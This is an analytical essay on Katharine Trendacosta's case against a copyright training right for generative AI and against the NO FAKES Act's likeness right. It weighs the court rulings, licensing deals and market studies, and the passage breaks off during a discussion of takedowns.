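# Katharine Trendacosta's case against expanding copyright to remedy the harms of generative AI

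## What does Trendacosta argue, and would requiring permission for AI training expand copyright?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from many existing works. This learning, called training, involves copying those works, which developers have mostly done without asking the copyright owners. Owners have sued, and in November 2025 the law professor Pamela Samuelson counted 59 cases in the United States, in the keynote that opens Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), a conference transcript. Katharine Trendacosta has argued since 2023 that requiring permission would be a mistake and would hurt artists, among others.

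Trendacosta is director of policy and advocacy at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, where she coordinates federal activism. She has a history degree from Columbia and a law degree from the University of Southern California. Before EFF, she spent many years as a writer and editor at io9, a science fiction and science website. According to her EFF staff page, *Katharine Trendacosta*, that experience led her to law school to learn more about copyright and fair use, the US rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission.

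Trendacosta thinks artists are right to fear that generative AI will take work from them. But she argues that a new right to permit or forbid training (a "training right") would not protect them, because the companies that commission most creative work would acquire that right through their standard contracts. She argues that it would also deprive ordinary people of a means of expression. She would rather see writers and artists bargain with their employers over AI, and she distrusts new property rights in a person's likeness for much the same reasons.

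Much of EFF's writing on AI and copyright is by Trendacosta's colleagues, but she apparently wrote *AI Art Generators and the Online Image Market* (April 2023), which contains the argument about training, with the novelist Cory Doctorow. In mid-2025 she argued against the NO FAKES Act, a US bill that would create a federal property right over digital replicas, which are computer-generated likenesses of a real person's face, body or voice. Her latest piece, *The Best Big Media Merger Is No Merger At All* (December 2025), explains why regulators should stop Hollywood studios from combining. An earlier one, *Why Companies Keep Folding to Copyright Pressure, Even If They Shouldn't* (August 2021), is about YouTube and Twitter and does not mention AI.

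On 13 November 2025 Trendacosta also moderated an EFF livestream, *This Title Was Written by a Human* (2025), where she made few claims of her own. According to Information Today's *EFFecting Change Webinar Explores the Hype and Fears Around Gen AI* (2025), she said that it is hard to tell what is real about generative AI and what is hype, that AI is a tool and should not push the people doing the work into the background, that nobody should have to use it, and that it is pitched to corporations as a way to hire fewer people. On copyright she asked the questions and the panelists answered. Tori Noble, an EFF staff attorney, said that rightsholders want copyright to expand until it covers any harm to their profits. (A rightsholder is whoever owns the copyright, often a publisher, label, studio or agency rather than the artist.) Samuelson, who chairs EFF's board and so is not quite an outside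 voice, said that two courts had so far found training to be fair use and that the other cases were hard to predict.

### YouTube's filter as a precedent

Trendacosta's 2021 post began with a letter in which members of the US House of Representatives asked Twitter to add "content protection technology" for free and hinted heavily that it should buy licences from the record labels. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform is not liable for what its users upload if it meets certain obligations. It must remove material after a complaint, without a court ruling first (a system called notice and takedown), and it must have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. Trendacosta objected that the labels wanted automatic filters and money, which is more than this law requires.

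Trendacosta's main example is Content ID, a filter that Google voluntarily built for YouTube to avoid a fight with large rightsholders. It compares each upload with a database of copyrighted material and flags matches as short as a few seconds. The rightsholder can then block the video or "monetize" it by taking the advertising revenue. By her figures, 90% of Content ID partners choose to monetize matches automatically, 95% of matches to music end in some form of monetization, and creators dispute fewer than 1% of matches. WatchMojo, one of the largest YouTube channels, estimated that about $2 billion in advertising revenue had gone to rightsholders instead of creators over six years.

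Fair use may well cover a short clip in a film review. But a reviewer who disputes a match by YouTube's filter gives up revenue while the dispute lasts and risks losing the channel, so hardly anyone is in a position to exercise this legal right. Most accept the claim or re-edit the video until the filter no longer flags it. Trendacosta reported that reviewers choose clips that will get past the filter over those that best make their point. YouTube also steers people towards licensed or free material, which lets companies argue that nobody ever needs to use their work without paying. She wrote that a norm of this kind "functionally eviscerates fair use".

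The dispute figure doesn't support all of that, because a rate below 1% could mean either that creators are too frightened to object or that nearly all the claims are correct. Her examples of error (a claim on the sound of typing, five notices on a recording of static) prove that the filter makes absurd mistakes, but not how often, and WatchMojo has money at stake. She does establish that a private arrangement, which no legislature voted for, can determine who gets paid for uses that the law may allow for free. The same thing could happen with AI training. If enough developers buy licences, a judge may come to see licensing as normal practice and free copying as theft from the licensing market.

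### What copyright protects, and where training comes in

For the law, the 2023 post sends readers to a companion piece by another EFF colleague, Kit Walsh's *How We Think About Copyright and AI Art* (2023). Copyright covers expression: these words, these lines, this melody. It does not cover facts, ideas, genres or an artist's style. And someone who does copy expression has still not infringed if the use is fair. US judges decide that by weighing four factors:

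- the purpose of the use, and in particular whether it is "transformative", which roughly means that it does something new and different with the work;
- the nature of the original, since creative works get more protection than factual ones;
- how much of the original the user took;
- the effect of the use on the market for the original, or on its value.

Samuelson's keynote shows how differently the two sides apply these factors. Plaintiffs argue that commercial companies copied whole creative works, sometimes from pirate sites, to build products that compete with those works, even though licences were available. The companies reply that authors write books to express something, whereas they analyse the books as data and copy no more than the analysis needs. They also say that the output does not reproduce the books and that nobody could license works on such a scale.

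In EFF's companion post, Walsh examines each stage of AI image generation, using Stable Diffusion as the example. Walsh thinks downloading pictures to analyse them is very likely fair use, because it is a necessary step towards making new images that don't infringe. Search engines copy in the same way. The finished model is about four gigabytes of observations on more than five billion images, or less than one byte per image, so it cannot contain copies of them all. If the generator reproduces a particular picture, the picture's owner may have a good claim, and Walsh would hold the user liable if a series of their prompts steered the generator to it. Citing privacy research, Walsh puts the chance of a near-copy at less than one in a million, with the risk concentrated in images that appear many times in the training data.

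The byte count is an average, so the model could still contain a few heavily duplicated pictures almost whole, as Walsh concedes. It also doesn't apply to the complete copies that developers make before the model exists, whose legality depends entirely on fair use. Walsh's point about human artists is more lasting. Some of the plaintiffs argued that the whole system was an unlawful adaptation of their pictures, even where no output resembled any of them. Walsh warned that a court that accepted this could put anyone who has copied the way a favourite artist draws eyes at legal risk.

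### Is a permission requirement new?

Walsh described the lawsuits as attempts to "alter and expand" copyright, but rightsholders disagree. Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, told The Politic's *Unfair Use* that a company already infringes copyright when it downloads unauthorised copies of books and copies them again in training. On that view, enforcing existing law would be enough.

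Both sides start from the same statute, which gives copyright owners the exclusive right to reproduce their works. Training reproduces those works, so the dispute is over whether fair use excuses the copying. Calling a permission requirement an expansion of copyright implies that fair use already allowed such copying before generative AI arrived. EFF can cite a long line of rulings that excused wholesale copying for search engines, plagiarism detection and Google's scanning of books. But none of those tools could generate new works such as novels, so it is reasonable to doubt that those rulings settle the question for generative AI.

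Trendacosta's argument depends less than her colleagues' on whether requiring permission would expand copyright. In the 2023 post, she asks the reader to "imagine" that training requires permission, then works out who would gain. Her prediction about contracts and bargaining power would be equally sound or unsound if a court found that existing law already requires permission.

In June 2025, two federal trial judges in northern California ruled within two days of each other on whether training language models on books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Anthropic later paid to settle the piracy claims. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative and ruled for the company. His ruling was narrow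 because, as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) summarises it, it covered only thirteen authors' books and was made on a record with no evidence of market harm.

Both judges rejected outright the authors' claim that training without a licence cost them licence fees, the argument that Trendacosta's YouTube story should make us look for. Every fair use deprives the owner of a fee for that use, so if the lost fee counted as harm, hardly any use could be fair. Lawyers call this the circularity problem. Alsup held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to exploit the market for training licences, and Chhabria called that market's existence "irrelevant". So far, then, the courts have not let the practice of paying for licences create a legal duty to pay. EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Corynne McSherry, Noble and Mitchell Stoltz filed in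 April to support Anthropic against a group of music publishers, relies on both judges' statements about this market.

#### Market dilution

Chhabria was far more receptive to another theory of harm, market dilution. Under this theory, training harms a work's market when the model's output competes with the work, even if no output copies it. The music publishers use Spotify as an example. It pays each rightsholder a proportional share of a pool of royalties, so every AI-generated song that draws listeners leaves a smaller share for everyone else, whether or not it resembles an existing song.

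If any theory in this litigation would expand copyright, it is dilution, because copyright has never protected a romance novelist from other people's romance novels. EFF's April brief makes three objections to the theory. First, the use on trial is Anthropic's copying of lyrics to build a general-purpose text generator, and what customers later do with it is a separate question. Second, a song that contains none of the original's protected expression is not a legal substitute for it, even if it draws some listeners away. Third, if new technology calls for new rules, Congress should write them.

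The second objection is by far the strongest. The first is hard to reconcile with the rest of the brief, which spends pages on the art that users make with AI as proof that training serves the purposes of copyright. If users' creations count in favour of fair use, it is hard to see why they should not also count against it when they do damage. EFF can also be answered from the text of the statute, whose fourth factor is the effect of the use on the "potential market for or value of" the work. Those words do not require the effect to come through a similar work, a limit that comes from the case law.

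Within the US government, the Copyright Office and the Justice Department have taken opposing positions on AI training. In May 2025 the Copyright Office issued a draft report concluding that some uses may qualify as fair and others may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The report also endorsed dilution. EFF replied in Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training* that the Office had made a policy judgment it had no business making, and that courts should follow precedent instead. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, asking the judge to treat the training of language models as fair use. The department called dilution "deeply flawed", according to the litigation blog ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld's *United States files Statement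 of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026).

Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, agrees with most of the Justice Department's statement. Matthew Sag is a law professor who has defended this reading of fair use for well over a decade. He stresses that Chhabria's remarks on dilution were dicta, meaning they were unnecessary to the decision and not binding, and that Chhabria made them without briefing from the parties. The department's statement doesn't bind the judge either. Its reasons are partly industrial, and Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, reported its warning that paid licensing would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage. Trendacosta reaches a similar conclusion about licensing out of concern for artists and the public, and someone who shares that concern has no particular reason to be persuaded by the department's concern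 for industry.

#### Where the copies came from

In August 2026 EFF filed another brief, jointly with Chamber of Progress, a tech-industry coalition many of whose partners build or sell generative AI. McSherry and Noble signed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), filed in a case that authors had brought over language models. The plaintiffs wanted a rule that training cannot be fair use unless the developer lawfully acquired every copy in the dataset. Alsup had voiced doubts in *Bartz* that favored such a rule, but he expressly left the question undecided.

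McSherry and Noble answer that fair use has never depended on good behaviour, and they borrow the example of a reporter who obtains a politician's papers under false pretences. They also describe the rule's effect on public datasets. Common Crawl, a small nonprofit, holds more than 9.5 petabytes of material from the open web, some of it inevitably infringing, and one study found that developers used its data to build at least 64% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023. Nobody could now trace and license all those pages. This argument is strong for researchers who rely on a collection somebody else made, but weaker for a company that goes to a pirate site itself to avoid paying for books. The brief's reasoning would cover both.

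The brief answers the dilution argument with the example of the novelist Naomi Novik, who told Congress in 2014 that she learned her craft by writing fan fiction. She "trained" on other people's books, as McSherry and Noble put it, and then published fantasy novels that compete with them. Her example shows why competition alone can't be the test. It is a weaker answer to the plaintiffs' actual fear, which is about the quantity of competing works, because Novik writes her books one at a time.

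#### The first appeal

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, decided on 29 September 2026, is the ruling hardest to reconcile with EFF's account. Ross, the AI company, lost in the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

Ross, a start-up founded by three computer science students from Toronto, made a product that took a legal question in plain English and returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free for anyone to copy. To train it, Ross hired a contractor to write some 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with better and worse answers. The contractor drew thousands of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. The trial court found that Ross had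 infringed 2,243 headnotes. Ross advertised against Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched to Ross. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for a panel of three judges that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The panel found that the headnotes were original enough to protect and that Ross, an aspiring direct competitor, had used them for a highly similar purpose.

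Ross's customers never saw a headnote and its output was lawful in every respect, but copying the headnotes in training still infringed. At least one kind of AI training therefore already needs permission in the states this appeals court covers (Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware), so requiring permission would not necessarily expand copyright. How far the ruling reaches is less clear. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, and a chatbot trained on novels among millions of other texts does not have the same relationship to any one novel that Ross had to Westlaw. Rightsholders still read the ruling broadly, as Madigan (2026) does in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents them. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) takes the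 opposite view. That group, whose president is Samuelson, thinks the judges did fair use a disservice and misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection where an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

The facts of the case also partly fit Trendacosta's 2023 warning. An established company that had trained its own AI search tool on the same headnotes won against a new rival.

A month later, EFF filed a brief in the OpenAI cases too. In *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, McSherry and Noble (2026) presented the brief as a defence of people neither side represents, including researchers, journalists and people with disabilities. In *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, Williams (2026) reviewed the rulings and pending cases on 5 November and found the question still unsettled.

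## Why does she think a right to control AI training would fail artists?

In a 2023 post for EFF, Trendacosta and Doctorow argued that a few companies that buy creative work can dictate pay and contract terms. These companies, which include the photo agency Getty Images, commission millions of works a year on standard terms that freelancers cannot negotiate. If the law created a right to control AI training, the companies would add a contract clause transferring that right to themselves, and artists would sign because they need the work. Trendacosta and Doctorow said this was already happening to voice actors. Game companies had them begin every recording session by waiving any right to control whether a model could learn from their voices.

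Under such a right, a firm that holds the training rights to everything it commissions could lawfully build a model when hardly anyone else could. They wrote that Getty's largest single expense is the fees it pays to creative workers, which gives it a strong reason to build a model that makes those fees unnecessary. They expected the same of the two publishers that control nearly all American comics, and of the company that dominates role-playing games. Meanwhile, someone running a weekly game with friends could not generate a picture for an important scene, and a child could not make a comic from text prompts, although such people rarely or never commission artists anyway.

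They conceded that artists would gain at first, because AI tools would disappear or get worse and so do less to push down pay. They expected the reverse in the "medium to long term", once the large firms had collected the rights and trained their own models. They gave no dates, so it is hard to say when this reversal should have happened. They also said little about artists who sell directly to the public and never sign such a contract.

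Trendacosta and Doctorow also worried that the surviving tools would limit what people could express. In 2023 anyone could download an open-source image generator and modify it. If only a few large companies could make or use these models, they wrote, our creative world would become "even more homogenous and sanitized". Large commercial generators already refused prompts that might produce nudity, which has a long history in art. Heavy-handed rules on "adult" material are especially hard on queer people, whose identities companies wrongly treat as sexual. Models also tend to reproduce whatever was common in their training data, for instance by drawing white people by default. Ownership explains the refusals better than this bias, since an open model picks up the same bias from the same pictures, though users can retrain an open model to address it.

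### A worked example

Suppose an illustrator earns $30,000 a year from an agency, from 60 commissions at $500 each. The agency holds the training rights to 2,000 of her pictures. It licenses ten million pictures, including hers, to an AI developer for $30 million a year, or $3 a picture, and passes a third of that on to the pictures' creators. (*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) reports that one large stock-image platform pays its contributors about that share of ordinary sales.) She gets $2,000 a year from the license. The agency then uses the developer's model for 15 jobs a year that would have gone to her, so she loses $7,500.

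| What happens | Her licence income | Her commissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trains a model | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| The developer trains for free | $0 | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| The developer pays and the agency passes on a third | $2,000 | $22,500 | $24,500 |
| The developer pays and the agency keeps it all | $0 | $22,500 | $22,500 |

The fee makes up for only four of the 15 lost commissions. The agency keeps $4,000 of what her pictures earned and no longer pays her the $7,500.

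But if she loses the same 15 commissions either way, she is still $2,000 better off than if the developer had trained for free. For a training right to leave her worse off, as Trendacosta and Doctorow predicted, she must lose more work under it than under free training. That may happen if the right gives her agency a model that no competitor can match. But free training would also give the agency a cheap model, and they did not compare the two cases.

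Carrier and Slater made a similar calculation with real figures in *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (2025). Stability AI was worth roughly $1 billion when its image generator, trained on more than two billion images, became famous. Giving the artists the company's entire value would have meant a single payment of 50 cents per image. An agency that licenses in bulk can earn much more. Shutterstock made $104 million from licensing content for AI in 2024, about a ninth of its revenue, according to Kaptur's *A Market on the Brink*.

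### Who gets paid under the deals so far

The record labels' disputes with AI companies are the closest thing to a test of her argument. Universal and Warner sued Suno and Udio, which make song-generating software, for training on the labels' recordings. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and granted it a licence. Warner did the same with Udio in November and with Suno a few days later, according to Music Business Worldwide.

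The labels seem to be planning to include their whole catalogues in AI training without consulting artists or songwriters, according to Complete Music Update's *US musicians’ union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026). They intend to ask only about particular uses, such as cloning a singer's voice. It is unclear what featured artists and songwriters will receive for the training, and session musicians will probably receive nothing.

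The American Federation of Musicians, the session musicians' union, sued both labels in June 2026. Its agreement with the industry has a "new use" clause, which requires a label to notify the union and pay the musicians when it puts a recording to a new use. The labels reply that the clause pays musicians what they would earn for a new recording session of the relevant kind. No union agreement sets a rate for AI training, so the labels say they owe nothing. The union calls this reading "nonsensical" (Complete Music Update, *AFM insists ‘new use’ clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI*, 2026). It argues that in 1999 the labels promised payment in exchange for the freedom to reuse recordings in ways nobody had yet thought of. In September the labels' motion to dismiss was before Judge Edgardo Ramos (Houghton, *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*, 2026). If he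 lets the case proceed, the labels may have to disclose the terms of their deals.

Later in June, 31 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers published an open letter to labels and music publishers, which Music Business Worldwide reprinted. They complained that musicians with existing contracts were receiving letters that opted them in to AI uses by default, and that those signing new contracts found AI clauses in them "as a standard condition of signing". Trendacosta and Doctorow had predicted almost exactly this three years earlier. The IFPI, the labels' international trade body, replied that its members' licences return revenue to artists and songwriters, but did not say how much.

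The music deals bear out the prediction about who would control the training right. They are weaker evidence that artists end up worse off, because session musicians would also get nothing if AI companies could train on music for free. The labels have licensed their catalogues to outsiders, whereas Trendacosta and Doctorow expected creative companies to train their own models.

Disney chose an outside developer too. In December 2025 it agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI's video generator, Sora, for three years and to buy a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, as Bloomberg Law's *Disney Licenses Characters to OpenAI, Takes $1 Billion Stake* (2025) reported. The deal excluded actors' likenesses and voices. OpenAI was to pay Disney at an undisclosed rate, according to *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*, so the money would have gone to the owner of the characters and not directly to the people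 who drew them. OpenAI shut Sora down in March 2026, ending the partnership, according to Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026). The companies had never finalised the deal, and no money had changed hands, as The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026) reported.

#### The Anthropic settlement

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* seems a better result for copyright, because it pays authors substantial sums. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 books, or about $3,000 per book. By April 2026, claimants had filed claims for 91.3% of the books, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued on 20 July. Under the plan that Publishers Weekly (2025) described, authors and publishers of trade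 and university press books split the money equally. For educational titles, the split depends on the contract.

Carrier and Slater wrote in 2025 that publishers and lawyers would take more than 60% of the settlement. The judge has since cut the lawyers' fee to about 6.8%, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). If authors and publishers split the rest equally, publishers and lawyers would together take about 53%. The first payments were due in the week of 23 November and were to cover only about 70% of what each claimant is owed, according to the Authors Guild's *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

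An author can therefore expect roughly $1,500 per book. The publisher gets the same amount, but for every eligible book on its list. Strauss (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Settlement Update* that Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles in the settlement, stands to receive about $21 million.

But Anthropic was paying for pirated copies, not for a licence to train. The company says that it trained none of its commercially released language models on either pirate library. The authors were also plaintiffs with a judge looking out for them, advantages they would lack in an ordinary licensing deal. Judge Alsup, who then had the case, delayed approval in September 2025 over fears that lawyers would force the deal "down the throat of authors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*. And as Carrier and Slater point out, nobody wrote the existing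 publishing contracts with AI training in mind. Publishers can draft future contracts to account for it.

### What happened when a stock-image platform admitted AI pictures

Trendacosta and Doctorow called artists' fear of losing work valid, but they thought most AI images did not replace paid work. For every AI image that replaces a cheap commission, they wrote, there are "countless more" that take away nobody's living, because the project would otherwise have had no picture. They compared this to machine translation, which they thought mainly let people read web pages they would never have paid someone to translate.

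Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam tested part of this claim. In December 2022 a large stock-image platform announced that it would let people sell AI-made pictures if they labelled them. For legal reasons, it did not allow AI-made pictures featuring real brands. Goldberg and Lam treated each search term, such as "tennis ball" or "Starbucks", as a market. They compared markets open to AI pictures with markets closed to them, before and after the change, so that anything affecting the whole platform would cancel out. Their data covered 1,841 markets, 395 of them for brands, with nearly 3.3 million images by about 62,000 artists.

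The newest estimates come from Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*:

| Change after AI pictures arrived | All pictures | Pictures made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

Buyers benefited. They bought far more pictures, and average quality rose by 10% on the researchers' measure. Goldberg told Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, that the artists who gave up were probably the weaker ones, and that he was not sure whether this was a bad thing.

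By rough arithmetic, a market with 100 sales before the change would have about 182 afterwards, 72 of human-made pictures and 110 of AI ones. Human artists would lose 28 sales, so about one AI sale in four would replace a human one and the other three would be new. This supports Trendacosta and Doctorow's 2023 claim that most AI pictures displace nobody, at least on this platform, but three new sales for each one replaced is far fewer than "countless". Losing more than a quarter of sales is also serious for artists who live on them. The ratio of new images to replacements may well be higher across all AI images, because hobbyists' pictures never go on sale.

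Goldberg and Lam could see only whether an image had ever sold by certain dates, which is an imperfect measure of sales. They also studied the effect of letting AI images into a shop, not whether the models were trained with permission. A fully licensed generator of the same quality would presumably have taken the same sales from human artists. This supports Trendacosta's case, because it means permission alone would not protect anyone's job. Goldberg and Lam nevertheless thought their results might justify some compensation for the owners of the works used in training.

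Evidence from other sites is mixed. On CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, one upload in six was made with AI, but these made up only 2.6% of sales in the year to May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found that illustrators on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, posted significantly less after a prominent image generator launched if they had not made AI their main tool. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic has to keep the same style from one picture to the next. The comics publishers in the 2023 post may therefore have found their illustrators harder to replace than Trendacosta and Doctorow feared, at least with that generation of tools.

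### Would licensing weaken the large AI companies?

Courtney Radsch, of the antimonopoly group Open Markets Institute, has argued that licensing can be a tool against monopoly. The argument has some appeal because free training material is worth most to the companies with the most computing power, and a duty to pay would give publishers and artists something to bargain with.

Carrier and Slater think such a duty would protect the largest AI companies from competition. No register lists who owns every work, most in-copyright books are out of print, and even a comment on Reddit belongs to whoever wrote it. Finding and paying these owners costs money start-ups do not have. Meta and Google need fewer licences because their terms of service let them train on what billions of people post, and Google has already scanned 40 million books. Owners may also refuse to license a product that threatens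 their own business. Courts have used fair use to prevent this, as when they let a small company, Connectix, copy Sony's console software to make PlayStation games run on ordinary computers. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected the same defence from Ross, another small company. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) noted that the trade bodies for record labels and music publishers had backed Ross's opponent.

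Suno and Udio don't fit this account well, because neither was a tech giant and both obtained licences. But they dealt with a few labels that own most popular music, and only after those labels had sued them. A start-up that wanted text or pictures from the open web would need licences from millions of owners. Carrier and Slater admit that data is only one source of power in the AI industry, so free training alone would not keep the market open.

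Xiyin Tang, a law professor, objects that fair use now protects giant companies from individual creators. That fairly describes many of the lawsuits, in which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on fair use against authors. But Tang has also written, in a passage that Carrier and Slater quote, that "a handful of large corporations" own most of the copyrights, and that more expensive licences would only enrich them. The two views are compatible, because an illustrator has little power against either an AI company or her own agency, and settling which of them owes the other money does little to help her.

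Artists' groups also want the chance to refuse, which a fee cannot provide. Elsila (2026), in *Musicians Take On A.I*, reported that the musicians' union demanded consent as well as compensation when it opened contract talks in March 2026. Trendacosta and Doctorow's argument suggests that a right to refuse does little for artists who have to waive it to get work.

That argument is persuasive for a right that artists can transfer by contract. But a legislature could create one that nobody can sign away, or forbid companies to make signing it away a condition of hiring. The 31 music organisations came close to asking for this when they wrote that consent should not be a condition of signing a new deal. Trendacosta and Doctorow did not discuss such a right in 2023. It would address their point about contracts, but it would make things harder for small developers and hobbyists, who would have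 to ask each artist for permission instead of buying it in bulk from an agency.

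## Why does she oppose a property right in a person's look and voice?

The NO FAKES Act would create a right in a person's face and voice, rather than in their pictures or songs. The owner could never sell it outright while alive. Trendacosta opposes the bill because she thinks it would expose lawful speech to censorship and still let studios and record labels take control of performers' digital replicas.

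For now, people who object to a replica rely mainly on the right of publicity under state law. The law firm Fenwick defines it as the right to control the commercial use of one's own identity. An advert that uses a clone of a singer's voice is plainly a commercial use, but a realistic fake video of a teacher insulting pupils, posted out of spite, may not be. The teacher might still be able to sue for defamation.

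### What the bill would do

The current text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give everyone a property right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A replica must be "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as a particular person, so a cartoon would not count.

Nobody else could own the right during the person's lifetime, even through bankruptcy or a court order. But the person could license it, exclusively if they chose, for up to ten years. The licence would have to be in writing, signed by the person, and include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. A minor's licence could last no more than five years, would need a court's approval, and would end when the minor turned 18. None of these conditions would apply if a union agreement that addresses digital replicas governed the licence.

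After death the right passes to heirs, who may sell it. It lasts ten years, and the owner can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death. Each renewal requires showing recent authorised public use of the likeness. Keeping an old film or recording on sale would count as use.

Anyone who publicly shared a replica would be liable if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that it was unauthorised. Labelling the replica as AI-made would not be a defence. News reports, documentaries, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody would not need permission, with some conditions. For example, a documentary must not give the false impression that the person took part. These exceptions would not cover sexually explicit replicas.

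Platforms would lose the protection of Section 230, the federal law that largely shields them from liability for what users post, because it does not extend to intellectual property claims. They could avoid liability by removing material as soon as feasible after a complaint. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads that match the "digital fingerprint" of the same material. The injured party could claim actual damages plus the violator's profits, or these fixed sums if they were higher:

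| Who is liable | Fixed damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that did not | $5,000 per copy or display, up to $750,000 per work |

### Could a performer sign the right away?

Trendacosta (2026) wrote in *Tell Congress*, a short call to action from 9 June, that the bill "does a laughable job of protecting artists". She argued that the real harm of a misleading replica is to privacy, but the bill would create "a property right that can easily be signed away". She expected the major studios and labels to demand that right in their contracts. She and Doctorow made the same argument about training in 2023.

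"Signed away" is too strong. In a post on the bill's 2024 version, EFF conceded that a living person could not completely transfer the right to a film studio or an advertising agency, and called such protections the best thing about the bill. Trendacosta also wrongly described the right as covering a person's "general style".

But a company can control a right without owning it. Suppose a 24-year-old singer's first record contract gives the label an exclusive ten-year licence to replicate her voice in recordings. Until she is 34, she cannot let anyone else do so. The label must then stop making new replicas, but it can keep selling recordings that already contain them, because the bill allows uses authorised by the licence to continue after it ends. The bill does not stop the label from making the licence a condition of the contract, or from asking for another ten years when she next needs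 a deal.

Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, independently reached similar conclusions. Rothman (2025), in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*, wrote that continued use makes the ten-year limit "less meaningful than it initially appears". She also asked whether a court would accept "in audio-visual works" as a reasonably specific description, which she thought would make the requirement "essentially useless". She goes further than Trendacosta in fearing that federal law would legitimise deceptive replicas, because a company with a broad licence could lawfully show the public a performer doing and saying things the performer never knew about.

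Rothman was writing about the 2025 version, which let an "authorized representative" license someone's replica without telling them. She found this chilling because many young athletes, singers and models have signed overreaching management contracts. The current text fixes this for adults by requiring them to sign for themselves, but a representative could still sign for a child with a court's approval.

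A label with an exclusive recording contract could also sue over unauthorised replicas of its artist's voice and send takedown notices, even if the artist had not licensed the replica right to it. This would not entitle the label to clone the singer's voice, but it would put the label in charge of much of the enforcement.

Trendacosta is wrong about the form of the transfer but largely right about what a powerful buyer could get. Performers might not end up worse off, though, because companies can already put replica clauses in their contracts. Where state law sets no limit on such clauses, a ten-year cap and a personal signature requirement would be an improvement. Trendacosta did not make this comparison in 2026.

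### Takedowns, filters and unmasking

Trendacosta had made the speech argument at more length than in the call to action in a June 2025 EFF post, written with her colleague Corynne McSherry. Techdirt also published the post, as *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed*. The two writers objected that the bill would require almost every internet gatekeeper to take material down on request, keep it down, remove the tools that made it, and identify the user who posted it.

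#### Filters

Trendacosta and McSherry based their argument on experience with copyright filters such as YouTube's, which Trendacosta had criticised in 2021. These filters mistake one musician's performance of a public-domain piece for another's, and they often fail to account for the context that makes a use lawful. No US law requires them, but under NO FAKES platforms would have to filter to avoid liability. In 2026 Trendacosta added that platforms would essentially have to look for "anything that might be a digital replica".

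The bill's text is narrower than that. A fingerprint must be so specific that a false match is practically impossible, and the bill disclaims any wider duty to monitor. A platform would have to block new copies of a reported clip, but it would not have to search for every fake of the same person. But people can often defeat an exact fingerprint by cropping the clip, so a cautious platform may well choose a looser filter than the law requires. Even a perfect match doesn't show why someone posted the clip, which may have been to debunk it.

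#### Takedowns

Trendacosta and McSherry called the exceptions for parody and commentary "cold comfort" for people who cannot afford to litigate. The takedown procedure mostly supports their view. Suppose a comedian posts a realistic AI parody of a senator ten days before an election. The senator's staff send an electronically signed notice stating a good-faith belief that no exception applies, and the platform removes the video.

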